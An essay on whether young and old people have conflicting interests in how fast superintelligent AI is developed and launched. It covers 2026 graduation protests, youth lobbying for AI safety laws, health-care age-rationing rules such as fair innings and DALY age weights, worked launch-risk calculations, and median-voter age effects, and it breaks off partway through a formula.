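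Very rapid change could hurt established workers as well. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market of 250 jobs in which firms can use AI workers at 70% of a human's wage. Employment fell by about 12 people on balance. Banning dismissals reduced the loss to five; AI still filled some openings that people would have taken. Most of the damage in the simulation therefore came from dismissals, whereas in the payroll data it has so far come from reduced hiring. If experienced workers began losing jobs exposed to AI in large numbers, a 50-year-old might want slower AI as much as a 22-year-old does, and the conflict would be between workers and retirees.

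### The commencement protests of May 2026

In May 2026 graduates at several American universities booed commencement speakers who talked about AI. On 8 May the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told arts and humanities graduates at the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and they booed. They cheered when she said that AI had played no part in their lives a few years earlier. The next day the music executive Scott Borchetta told booing graduates at Middle Tennessee State University to "deal with it", as Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reports. On 15 May graduates of the University of Arizona repeatedly jeered Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, although he acknowledged their fear that jobs were disappearing.

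Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, asked students why they objected. Sami Wargo, 21, joined in booing an AI expert from the software company Adobe at Marquette University, where students had petitioned for a different speaker. She had applied for about 30 jobs without success and thought the choice "a little bit tone deaf" when AI threatened her class's prospects. Olivia Malone, 22, who was about to start law school, objected that Arizona had penalised students for using AI and then invited Schmidt, who champions it, to speak. Students at Arizona also objected that Schmidt's name appears in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not in itself imply wrongdoing.

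The protests are weak evidence of what young people want done about AI. Nobody counted how many graduates booed, and a crowd can object to a speaker for many reasons. Polls are a better guide to the general mood. About 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in a 2025 Harvard poll, and a Gallup survey found that enthusiasm for AI among young Americans fell from 36% to 27% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Yet about half of the young people Gallup surveyed use AI daily or weekly. In their quoted remarks, neither Wargo nor Malone asked for slower development or mentioned extinction.

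### Encode and the laws it campaigned for

Encode, the best-known youth organisation on AI, has worked mainly on catastrophic risks. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, while she was in high school. According to The Hindu, it took inspiration from youth movements on climate change and gun control, and later had about 900 active members in 30 countries. It has since become a professional lobbying group. Its co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, led a campaign against federal provisions that would have overridden state AI laws.

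Encode co-sponsored SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers disclose more about safety. The law also protects employees who report dangers and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties against companies that break it, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Revanur also helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which she discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, reports that both laws set standards and reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. Both define catastrophe to include disasters much smaller than human extinction.

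At the federal level, Encode claims credit for a provision requiring a positive human action by the president to launch a nuclear weapon. It also secured language in a Senate report directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise making AI reliable, secure and easier to understand. It filed a legal brief in favour of keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control.

Encode's priorities differ from the complaints at the graduation ceremonies, so the group can't be assumed to speak for everyone its members' age. The two state laws and the nuclear provision are about catastrophe, the DARPA research is about keeping military AI under control, and the OpenAI campaign was about who governs the company. The campaign against federal override protects state laws of every kind, which could include laws on jobs, but none of these measures would directly create or protect an entry-level job. The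 two state laws also don't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

### Different remedies for jobs and for catastrophe

The job argument and the longevity argument both set young against old, but they support different policies. A government could respond to the job argument by subsidising apprenticeships, paying for training or supporting graduates while they look for work. If Lambert and Schindler are right, firms could help by learning to supervise and train beginners who work remotely. They write that "more dramatic policy remedies" would be necessary if AI were the main cause. An 80-year-old who hopes for new treatments could support all the milder measures because, although they might raise her taxes, they would not delay medical research.

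A pause in training the most powerful models might lower the risk of catastrophe, but it would do much less for graduates who need work now, because firms could keep replacing junior staff with the models they already have. To protect entry-level jobs by slowing AI, a government would have to slow the use of AI in offices, which it could do without slowing its use in medical research.

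## Age rules in health care: fair innings, life-year weights and pandemic triage

Most of the calculations so far have given a year of life at age 80 the same weight as a year at age 20. Health services have long had to ask whether to do this, because they sometimes have more patients than beds, organs or drugs. Philosophers, economists and doctors have proposed several rules for deciding which patients to treat first. Bostrom applies some of these rules to AI, but they often favour different people.

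### Harris and the normal span of life

In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) imagines a kidney dialysis programme with one place left. A friendless widower of 70 and a mother of 40 with three young children both need it. Most people would choose the mother, but Harris first argues that age should not be the reason. Neither patient knows how long they have left, and each wants to live out the rest of their life. If they want this equally strongly, refusing either is equally unjust. On this view, which Harris calls the anti-ageist argument, the hospital should toss a coin.

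His fair innings argument makes an exception for people who have already had a normal span of life, which he puts at 70 years. (In cricket, an innings is a player's turn to bat.) Everyone has an equal claim to reach 70. People who have passed it have had their share, and may have to forgo treatment that someone else needs to get that far. The argument depends on the years a patient has already lived, so a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old have equal claims even though the younger probably has longer left. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, suggests that a fair innings may now be 80 years.

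Harris doubted that the threshold would stay at 70. A 30-year-old could claim a place ahead of a 40-year-old because he had already lived ten years longer than she had. A 20-year-old could then make the same claim against her. If hospitals accepted this reasoning, they would always save the younger patient, and the threshold would fall towards zero. Harris considered the reply that a full life takes about 70 years, just as most people need about seven minutes to run a mile. A runner given four minutes has no fairer a chance than one given three, and someone who dies at 40 has missed a full life just as someone who dies at 30 has. He found this only partly convincing, because people also value how far they get, even if they don't finish.

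He would therefore use the fair innings argument only when doctors cannot save everyone who wants to live, and only when no reasonable person would deny that one patient is nearing old age and the other is not. In other cases he would choose by lot.

Harris also rejects the rule of simply saving as many years of life as possible. If everyone lived to 70, saving one 10-year-old would gain 60 years and saving five 60-year-olds would gain only 50, so following this rule would mean letting five people die to save one. It would also mean giving 121,000 people an extra month each rather than giving 1,000 people an extra ten years each, because the first option adds slightly more time in total.

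Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* describes a narrower idea, that failing to reach a normal lifespan is unfair when the cause is purely how society is arranged. On this view, it is unjust for someone to die at 30 for lack of a dialysis machine, whereas dying at 30 from an untreatable cancer is a misfortune.

A more damaging objection is that age is a poor guide to how good a life someone has had. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that fairness cannot justify giving old patients low priority, because their lives have differed so much, partly through injustices of race, class, gender and disability. A woman of 75 who has been ill since childhood has reached Harris's threshold without having had much of the good life it is supposed to represent.

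### Williams's sliding scale

The British health economist Alan Williams partly met this objection by counting health as well as years. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) measures a fair innings in the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a person can expect over a whole life, including those already lived. Some of his colleagues were surprised, because he and Harris had argued in print ten years earlier over whether health services should use QALYs at all.

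Aki Tsuchiya and Paul Dolan explain his method in a chapter of *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, edited by Mason and Towse (2008). At birth, British men in the two highest social classes could expect 66 QALYs, and men in the two lowest could expect 57. Suppose the public would accept a somewhat lower average if both groups could have the same. The equal amount that people consider just as good as the present unequal one is the fair innings, which Williams provisionally set at 61 QALYs. An extra QALY for group a then counts for more or less than one for group b according to the formula

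weight of a relative to b = (H_b / H_a)^(1 + r)

Here H is each group's expected lifetime QALYs, and r measures how strongly people dislike inequality. If they don't mind it, r is −1 and every QALY has the same weight. When r is 2, the fair innings for two groups of equal size is 61, and an extra QALY for a man in the lowest classes counts about 1.55 times as much as one for a man in the highest.

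The formula also favours the young, because people who have survived longer can expect a longer life in total. An American of 20 can expect to die at about 80, and an American of 80 at about 89. If r is 2 and quality of life is ignored, an extra year for the 20-year-old counts about 1.4 times as much as one for the 80-year-old. If both would die today without treatment, their lifetimes would be 20 and 80 years, and the first extra year for the 20-year-old would count 64 times as much.

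Under this formula, the younger person always has the stronger claim if other things are equal, which is the result that troubled Harris. But other things are often unequal, and Tsuchiya and Dolan report that, for small improvements in health, social class mattered more than age. Old men in the lowest classes had priority over young men in the highest until the older men were past 80.

Williams concluded that fairness requires "greater discrimination against the elderly" than maximising health alone would. He counted himself among those who would lose, and *One and done* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

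Grimley Evans (1997), a professor of geriatric medicine, argued against rationing by age in *The rationing debate*. He reported that the British health service already gave older people worse treatment for heart attacks and cancer, which caused premature deaths and unnecessary disability. This is a serious practical problem for Williams's proposal, because if doctors already undertreat old patients without admitting it, an official weight against those patients would count their age twice.

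### Weights for each year of age

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease, once used a different kind of age weighting. The study counts losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In its original version, a year lived at age x had a weight of

C·x·e^(−βx)

with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04. The weight is zero at birth, peaks at 1/β, which is age 25, and then declines. *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time* explains that the value of C has no deeper meaning. The researchers chose it so that the weights left the world's total DALYs for 1990 unchanged.

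| Age | Weight of one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 1.52 |
| 40 | 1.34 |
| 60 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.54 |

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, based the weights on the fact that children and old people depend on adults. When a 35-year-old parent falls ill, her children and her own parents may suffer too. Unlike Harris's and Williams's reasons, this one depends on what other people need from the patient. It also gives a different ranking, in which a year at age 5 counts for less than a year at 60, although a five-year-old is much further from having had a fair innings.

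For adults, the weights widen the gap between young and old. The remaining years of an average 20-year-old American would count as about 66 years, and those of an average 80-year-old as about 4.5. The younger person's death would be about 15 times as great a loss, compared with about six times without the weights. These figures leave out the study's 3% discount on future years, which would narrow the gap.

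Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-adjusted life years*, found the implications of the age weights unacceptable. The weights also assumed that people everywhere value young adults most. *Assessing the disease burden of Yi people by years of life lost*, a study in Yunnan, China, left out the weights because China traditionally values the years of children and the elderly.

The Global Burden of Disease study dropped age weighting in its 2010 edition, so a year now counts the same at every age. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the study, says it made the change after criticism and consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. The study's researchers have since argued that DALYs should measure only how much health people have lost.

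### The argument that everyone passes through every age

In his 1988 book *Am I My Parents' Keeper?*, the American philosopher Norman Daniels defended age rules on the grounds that people who live long enough go through every age, while race and sex are usually fixed. A hospital that gives 30-year-olds more care than 80-year-olds can treat everyone equally over a whole life, because each person gets more care when young and less when old. Giving white patients better care than black patients, by contrast, makes black people worse off throughout their lives.

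Daniels asks how a sensible person would spread a fixed amount of health care over her whole life if she did not know her current age. She might use most of it to reach old age and leave less for prolonging life at the end. Many people die before 80, so she might never use care that she saved for later. Taking treatment from her 80-year-old self to help her 30-year-old self would then move care within her own life, without taking any from other people.

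*Systemising triage*, a comparison of pandemic guidelines, cites a similar point by Persad and colleagues in defence of age rules: everyone who is old now was once young enough to have had priority.

This holds only if the same rule was in force when older people were young. If a government introduced Daniels's scheme tomorrow, people who are now 80 would lose care without having received the extra care in youth. The scheme would take a lifetime to even out, and a rule that doctors adopt for a few weeks in an emergency doesn't last long enough to do so.

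People's lives also differ too much for one plan to suit everyone. Women live longer than men on average, so an age limit denies them more care. Someone whose relatives often live to 95 might prefer to save more care for later. Some people would choose a smaller chance of a very long life over a larger chance of a normal one, and that choice is not obviously foolish.

### Death at 20 and death in infancy

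A newborn has had no innings, so Williams's approach gives her a stronger claim than a 20-year-old's. She would also lose more years by dying. Yet many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan offers an explanation, the time-relative interest account, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002).

McMahan accepts that death is bad because it takes away a good future. But he thinks how bad it is also depends on how closely the person who dies is connected to the person who would have lived that future. A 20-year-old has memories, plans and attachments that she would carry into later life. A newborn has almost none, and the adult she would become would remember nothing of being a baby. He therefore gives less weight to the future the newborn loses.

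*The badness of death and priorities in health* illustrates this with numbers. An infant who dies loses 86 years and a 15-year-old loses 71, so counting years alone favours saving the infant. If the infant's weak connection to her future halves the weight of those years, her loss falls to 43 and the 15-year-old takes priority. A 20-year-old who would have lived to the same age loses about 66 years, so she would also take priority over the infant.

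The result depends on the weight of one half, which is only an example. At any weight above about 0.77, the infant would again take priority over the 20-year-old. *The badness of death and priorities in health* acknowledges that the weights need more thought.

McMahan's account gives much less reason to treat young and old adults differently. An 80-year-old with a clear mind is strongly connected to the person she will be at 85, so the account gives no reason to discount the years she has left, though it might if she had severe dementia.

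Davies comes close to the opposite view about small children. He sees a limited case for giving them priority, because people who die in childhood are always among the worst off. A child who dies at one month has had less life than almost anyone, whatever she was able to want or plan. The choice between Davies and McMahan depends on whether fairness is about how much life a person has had or about what death takes from her as she is now.

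### Intensive care in March 2020

Italy had about 5,100 intensive care beds before COVID-19, between eight and nine per 100,000 people. *When Outcomes Diverge* reports that at the worst point in Lombardy, the first region hit, demand for beds exceeded supply by at least half, and about 1,500 patients needed mechanical ventilation.

On 6 March 2020 SIAARTI, the Italian society of intensive care doctors, published guidance on whom to admit when beds run out. It warned that an age limit "may ultimately need to be set". The aim was to keep scarce beds for patients with a much better chance of survival and more years to live, to do the most good for the most people. Admitting patients in order of arrival would have filled the beds early and shut out people doctors could have saved. *Intensive and pharmacological care in times of COVID-19* calls SIAARTI's approach "moderately utilitarian".

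The guidance had other safeguards. In *Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments*, Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues (2020) wrote that hospitals could ration beds only after trying to find more and considering whether they could move patients elsewhere. Doctors were to apply the same criteria to all patients, whether or not they had COVID-19, and to review each patient's treatment every day. Vergano and colleagues had also written the original guidance, but they did not mention an age limit in this summary, published in English the following month. They asked doctors to consider age together with other illnesses and the patient's previous ability to function.

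SIAARTI used age to predict how much good a bed could do, whereas Harris's fair innings argument uses it to judge how much life a patient has already had. The difference matters when the older patient is more likely to survive. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 40% chance of surviving on a ventilator and an 80-year-old has a 60% chance. A doctor who wants to save the most lives would pick the 80-year-old, but one who wants to save the most years would pick the 20-year-old, who would gain about 24 years on average, compared with six for the 80-year-old, if survivors recover a normal life expectancy. SIAARTI wanted to save both lives and years, and *The Italian document*, which accompanied later Italian guidance, explains that survival came first and years of life second.

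Critics of age limits object that they discriminate. A limit of 80 would turn away a fit woman of 81 and admit a very sick man of 79, even if she were more likely to live. Doctors can avoid this by judging each patient's chances, with age as one piece of evidence. People who think everyone's life has equal worth, however much of it is left, still object, because a doctor who counts future years will usually favour the young. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* (Hostiuc, Negoi and colleagues, 2021) traces the arguments for using age to utilitarian ethics and to distributive justice, including an equal right to reach an advanced age.

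Other countries disagreed about the fair innings idea, which *Systemising triage* found in only a few guidelines. The intensive care society in Australia and New Zealand put younger patients first because they had "lived through fewer life stages", but only when patients had similar clinical priority. Canada's medical association suggested something similar, and Pakistan's bioethics committee divided patients into five age ranges. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected fair innings, which the Spanish ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity.

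Using age only to break ties between similar patients is easier to defend than an age limit. It affects fewer people, and it never gives a bed to someone with a much worse chance of survival just because she is young. But ties may be common when hundreds of patients have the same disease and doctors can predict survival only roughly, so age could still decide many cases.

During the pandemic, vaccinating the oldest people first saved the most years of life in several countries. A rule of saving the most years could therefore put an 80-year-old first in line for a vaccine but last for a ventilator.

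### How the public weighs lives of different ages

The best-known attempt to quantify public opinion is *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, a 1994 article by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney that reported surveys of 3,000 American households. Respondents chose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different ages. The median respondent valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds.

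The respondents cannot have been counting only the years people had left. A 20-year-old has two to three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so counting years would equate her with two or three 60-year-olds. The respondents may have thought, like Harris, that a 60-year-old has already had most of a normal life, or, like Murray, that young adults have more people to support, but their choice doesn't show which.

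*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that in studies using imaginary cases, people's preferences fitted fair innings best, followed by proportional shortfall and then severity of illness. Proportional shortfall ranks patients by the share of their remaining healthy life that an illness would take. Under that rule, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who will both die today without treatment have equal claims, because each would lose all the healthy life they have left.

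Discussion reveals more disagreement than a survey question does. *Valuing child and adolescent health* reports on focus groups with members of the public. Many participants would put a child before an adult if they had to choose, but some would put the adult first because a family might depend on that person. Others said that a health service should treat everybody equally. Participants were much more willing to favour younger people over those aged 70 or 80 and above, often because they felt the older people had already had a fair innings.

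## Applying fair innings and age weights to AI risk

Hospitals use age rules to decide which patient gets a bed or a drug. Deciding whether to launch superintelligence would be different, because it could kill or save people of every age at once. A hypothetical example shows how much that decision depends on which age rule is used.

In a simple example, three people aged 20, 50 and 80 can expect to live another 60, 32 and 9 years, and their government must launch a superintelligence today or never. The launch has a 30% chance of killing all three, and if it succeeds, each of them gains 20 years. The 20-year-old would have a 70% chance of living another 80 years, which is 56 years on average, four fewer than without the launch. The 50-year-old would gain 4.4 years on average and the 80-year-old 11.3. Together the three would gain 11.7 years on average, so a government that counted every year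 equally would launch, as it would at any risk below about 37%. If each person considered only their own life, the 20-year-old would accept a risk of up to 25%, the 50-year-old 38% and the 80-year-old 69%.

These numbers are arithmetic and do not come from Bostrom, although he also considers a gain of 20 years, for a scenario in which AI improves medicine without stopping ageing. The example treats the years people have left as certain and assumes that the treatments work immediately, even for the 80-year-old. It also ignores ordinary medical progress, people not yet born and the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

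### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, strengthens the case for speed. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom cites this gap in reply to a possible objection to this argument, that poor countries have young populations and young people can wait. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left. This part of his case depends on the new treatments reaching poor people. He acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more, but leaves that question aside.

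Old people are worse off than young people by some measures and better off by others. Bostrom considers four such measures, and the table applies each to the three people. For the first three, the table divides each person's gain or loss by their number of years, so someone with half as many years counts twice as much. Other weights would give different figures.

| Measure of how well off someone is | Effect on the best launch date, according to Bostrom | Highest acceptable risk in the example |
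|---|---|---|
| None (every year counts equally) | No change | 37% |
| Years remaining | Earlier | 51% |
| Years already lived | Later | 31% |
| Total lifespan | Earlier in rich countries | 37% |
| "Full cup" at about 70 | Much later | 0%, if life gets longer but no better |

Judging people by the years they have left favours the old, since being close to death seems unfortunate. In the example, a year for the 80-year-old counts nearly seven times as much as a year for the 20-year-old. But this measure leaves out a person's past. By this measure, an 80-year-old with nine years left is worse off than a 20-year-old who will die of a genetic disease at 30.

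Comparing people's claims by the years they have already lived favours the young, and Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at age 30. There is only one dose of a therapy, which would let whoever receives it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

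Bostrom's example works because both patients would die at the same age without the therapy. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) quotes a case in which a drug would give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Choosing the 70-year-old would mean one person dying at 20 and the other at 80, which seems much less fair than deaths at 30 and 70. Bostrom's example does not count against favouring the young in this case, where the two patients would die at different ages without the drug.

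### Total lifespan

Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans. This gives the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old equal claims and favours the 20-year-old over the 70-year-old.

He thinks this measure favours an earlier launch in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, people now around 80 may have the shortest total lives. Younger people can expect decades of medical progress, while people much older than 80 have already lived a long time. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die.

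His conclusion depends on how much ordinary medicine improves. In the example, the 20-year-old would die at 80, the second person at 82 and the 80-year-old at 89, so the 80-year-old is the best off and the acceptable risk falls very slightly. Medical progress would have to add more than nine years to the 20-year-old's life to reverse this. Williams's formula, which also compares whole lifetimes, would lower the acceptable risk from 37% to about 36% if r is 2.

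Bostrom also considers a breakthrough that lets people live to 200 without superintelligence. If it came in a few decades, the 20-year-old would probably live to use it and the 80-year-old would not. The 80-year-old would then be far worse off by total lifespan, which would give her interests more weight. But the 20-year-old would also have three times as many years to lose in a catastrophe as without the breakthrough.

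A bigger problem for Bostrom is that a failed launch would itself make some people much worse off than others. Adler and colleagues measure the well-being of each person's whole life, then give more weight to gains in lives that have gone less well. They prove that reducing a young person's risk of death is then worth more than reducing an older person's. This holds even if both would gain equally in expected well-being, provided that they have the same income and the same risk of death at each age. It also holds whether the weighting applies to the lives people can expect or to the lives they end up having.

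Their proof covers small changes in risk, but the second way to make the adjustment is easy to apply to the example. Suppose every doubling of lifespan adds the same value. A successful launch would let the three people live to 100, 102 and 109, while a failed one would kill them at 20, 50 and 80. The highest acceptable risk falls from 37% to about 24%, mainly because the rule treats dying at 20 as so bad, and a government using it would reject the 30% gamble. If the government used the square root of lifespan instead, which gives less extra weight to short lives, the limit would be about 31% and it would narrowly accept the gamble.

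Bostrom's prioritarian case for speed gives people more weight the worse off they would be without a launch. The case is much weaker if priority also depends on how badly off a failed launch would leave people, because such a failure would leave the young worst off.

Young people are not always better off. A 20-year-old with a fatal illness is worse off than most people his age because he has fewer years left and will have a shorter life overall, and he has as much reason as an 80-year-old to want an early launch. A prioritarian who knew people's health would have less need to consider their age.

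### The full cup

Bostrom's fourth measure treats a person as a cup that life fills by about age 70. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer makes nobody significantly better off. He accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, because very long lives would be worth less and a successful launch would bring smaller benefits. Old people would have little to lose, but young people would get extra weight because they might die before 70, and an early launch could raise that risk.

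The next table shows the average change for each person if the government launches at a 30% risk. It sets the full cup at 75 years, between Bostrom's 70 and the 80 that Savulescu suggests for a fair innings. It also includes the age weights that the Global Burden of Disease study used before 2010.

| Rule | Aged 20 | Aged 50 | Aged 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | −4 | +4.4 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
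| Old Global Burden of Disease weights | −14.0 | −2.2 | +3.1 | −13.1 |
| Years after 75 count for nothing | −16.5 | −7.5 | 0 | −24 |

Only the first rule favours a launch. Under the Global Burden of Disease weights, a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 19%. Under the full cup, no risk is worth taking, because the 20-year-old and the 50-year-old would reach 75 anyway and the 80-year-old already has. Setting the limit at 70 gives the same result, with losses of 15 years for the 20-year-old and six for the 50-year-old.

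In reality, some 20-year-olds die before 75, and a successful launch might save them. That would justify a 30% risk only if the average 20-year-old would otherwise lose 16.5 of the 55 years between 20 and 75, far more than Americans lose at present death rates.

A better quality of life can reverse the result. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, but years after 75 still count for nothing. Measured in years at today's quality, the 20-year-old gains 22 on average, the 50-year-old gains 10 and the 80-year-old gains nothing, so only the younger two have a reason to want the launch. Life would have to become at least 43% better for them to accept the 30% risk. If every year counted equally, the 20-year-old would need an improvement of about 7%, and all three would then favour the launch.

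The Global Burden of Disease weights, which reflect how much other people depend on someone, might also stop making sense after a successful launch. If AI gave a 100-year-old the health of a 40-year-old, others might depend on her as much as they do on a 40-year-old.

### Do years after 70 matter less?

Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. People may see little value in living past 70 because they associate it with pain, loneliness and declining abilities. He sees no reason why a year of life would lose its value at 70 if AI restored people's health and their friends and family also lived longer.

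Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues (1999) give this some support in *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences*. They surveyed 17,707 outpatients and found that older people valued life in their current health less than younger people did, mostly because their health was worse.

Bostrom also argues that people over 80 are the best judges of life at that age and often value it highly. He cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), in which 414 patients said how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Although only 31% rated their quality of life as very good or excellent, 69% would give up at most a month. On average, patients considered a year in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health.

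The patients' relatives and other representatives expected them to give up more time than they would, and about a fifth of these representatives were wrong by at least three months. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. Tsevat suggests that people adapt to illnesses they once thought they could not bear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*.

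This is good evidence against the idea that old people in poor health no longer care how long they live. But it doesn't show that they value a year at 80 as much as a year at 30, because both options in the question consisted of time after 80. If every month after 70 had only a tenth of its former value, a patient would give the same answer, since both options would lose the same proportion of their value. The full cup, as Bostrom describes it, allows later years to have some value.

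The study also excluded patients in hospice care or psychiatric wards, patients with short stays, and patients who could not answer the question. Even among those who answered, views differed widely, and 6% preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

Other old people may care more about their health. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, report that a national sample of older Americans considered ten years in imperfect health equal to 6.9 years in perfect health. They would give up about 31% of their time for perfect health, compared with 19% for the hospital patients. The comparison is rough because the hospital patients were asked about one year instead of ten.

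The hospital patients' answers also make it harder to argue that old people should accept a large risk just to be healthier. If they regarded a risk of death as equivalent to losing the same share of their time, they would accept a 19% risk on average for excellent health but no extra years. More than two thirds would accept at most about 8%. Bostrom can reply that AI might make life much better than excellent health does now, but the patients were not asked about that.

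Critics of Bostrom could also treat the full cup as a rule about fairness instead of a claim about what makes life good. Harris accepts in his fair innings argument that old people may want to live as much as anyone, so evidence that 80-year-olds value their lives does not refute the argument.

Bostrom treats fair innings as a separate view because it depends on what other people get. He suggests that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer too. Someone who died at 80 just before a successful launch might then seem to have missed most of a normal life, which would be a reason to hurry. But people do not usually say that someone who died at 80 in 1900 was treated unfairly because later generations would live longer. Until a launch succeeds, the normal lifespan is still today's, and by that standard the 20-year-old has the stronger claim.

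### Why a single launch is different

Norman Daniels defends age rules on the ground that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. In *Justice between Age Groups* (1983), he applies this argument only to lasting institutions that cover people's whole lives, and says it does not justify isolated age rules adopted by particular doctors or hospitals. The argument therefore may not justify delaying AI for the sake of the young, even though an 80-year-old has already been 20.

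Superintelligence would launch only once, so people could not take turns bearing the harm of a delay. If a government delayed the launch by ten years, more than half of today's 80-year-olds would die before it happened, and today's 20-year-olds would never face the same harm when they reached 80.

Daniels's argument does not justify hurrying either. An early launch would expose the 20-year-old to a 30% risk of losing 60 years of life, a risk that today's 80-year-old did not face at 20.

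In the example, a sensible person planning her whole life would want the launch to come when she was old, because she would have few years to lose and 20 to gain. Everyone else would want the same for themselves. But there is only one launch, so it can't come late in life for both the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old.

A planner who did not know her age, and was equally likely to be any of the three people, would gain 3.9 years on average from the launch, so she might choose it. But her choice would trade a loss to the 20-year-old for a gain to the 80-year-old, a different person, and Daniels's defence of age rules covers only trade-offs within one life.

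According to *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* (2009), Daniels allows people to receive different benefits at different ages, but expects each generation to receive roughly the same benefits in proportion to what it contributes. An AI launch that let 20-year-olds live for centuries but came too late for most 80-year-olds would not meet that condition. *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) argues that a theory of justice between age groups is incomplete unless it also covers fairness between people with long and short lives.

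New technology causes a milder form of this problem in ordinary health care. Daniels considers an old patient who is refused dialysis under an age rule and complains that dialysis did not exist when she was young. He replies that each generation gives up the best treatments available when it is old, but has better access to the best treatments available earlier in its life. But he admits this is a worse trade-off when technology improves very quickly.

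His defence applies better to a permanent AI safety rule than to a single launch. Suppose every new model had to pass a 90-day safety test before release. The wait would disadvantage 80-year-olds the most, but today's 20-year-olds would face the same disadvantage at 80 if the rule lasted 60 years. A rule adopted in 2026 would have to stay in force until 2086, and AI might change faster over those decades than dialysis ever did.

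## How far an older electorate would change the choice of AI speed

Elections help decide how much each age group's interests count, and voters are older on average than the population as a whole. Half of all Americans are under 39, but half of those who vote in midterm elections are over about 55. If older people benefit from faster AI development, an ageing electorate might push a government to speed it up. A standard model of voting suggests that this effect would be modest, at least compared with the difference between the speeds a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would prefer.

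### The median voter

The economists Duncan Black and Anthony Downs developed the median voter model in the 1940s and 1950s. Suppose five people must decide by majority vote how long to wait before launching a superintelligence, and their preferred waits are 0, 4, 8, 11 and 23 years. A proposal to wait eight years beats one to wait 11, because the three people who want eight years or less prefer it, and beats one to wait four, because the three who want eight years or more prefer it. The person who wants to wait eight years is the median voter, and no other proposal can defeat the one she prefers.

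How strongly people at either end feel doesn't affect the result. If the person who wants 23 years wanted 100 instead, eight years would still win. Old people therefore change the result only by making up more of the electorate, not by becoming more impatient.

The model works only if everyone likes a proposal less the further it is from their own choice. Some people may not feel this way about AI. They might want a permanent ban but prefer an immediate launch to a short pause, because they think a short pause only gives rival countries time to catch up. With enough such voters, a launch could beat a pause, a pause could beat a ban and a ban could beat a launch, so no proposal would win against all the others.

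### The ages of voters

The median American adult is about 48, and the median voter is older because turnout rises with age. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2018 midterms, 36% of citizens aged 18 to 29 said they had voted, compared with 49% of those aged 30 to 44, 60% of those aged 45 to 64 and 66% of those over 65. People tend to overstate how often they vote, but the pattern by age is reliable. With today's age distribution, these rates would make the median midterm voter about 54.

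The median voter was probably slightly older in November 2026. The Moderate Voice's *Young people turned out in near-record numbers for the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that an estimated 27% of people aged 18 to 29 voted, the second-highest figure for a midterm in at least 30 years. Yet people under 30, who are about a fifth of all adults, cast only 10% of the votes, according to an early estimate in *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) by CIRCLE, a research centre on young voters at Tufts University. CIRCLE later raised its estimate to 11%, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Suffers Midterm Blow as 70% of Young Women Vote Democrat* (2026). A reasonable guess for the median age is 55, give or take two years.

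Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, with a median age of about 50. Its median adult is about 55 and its median voter about 58. In the 2021 general election, 37% of people in their twenties voted, compared with 71% of those in their sixties, though turnout fell to 62% among those aged 70 and over.

### From ages to acceptable risk

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the grandmother, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining catastrophe risk each year and a successful launch gives everyone another 1,400 years of life on average. Comparing the chance of dying during a wait with the safety gained by waiting, as Bostrom does, then gives the highest risk at which a person with mortality hazard μ would do better to launch than to go on waiting:

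(μ − m₁)/(μ + r)

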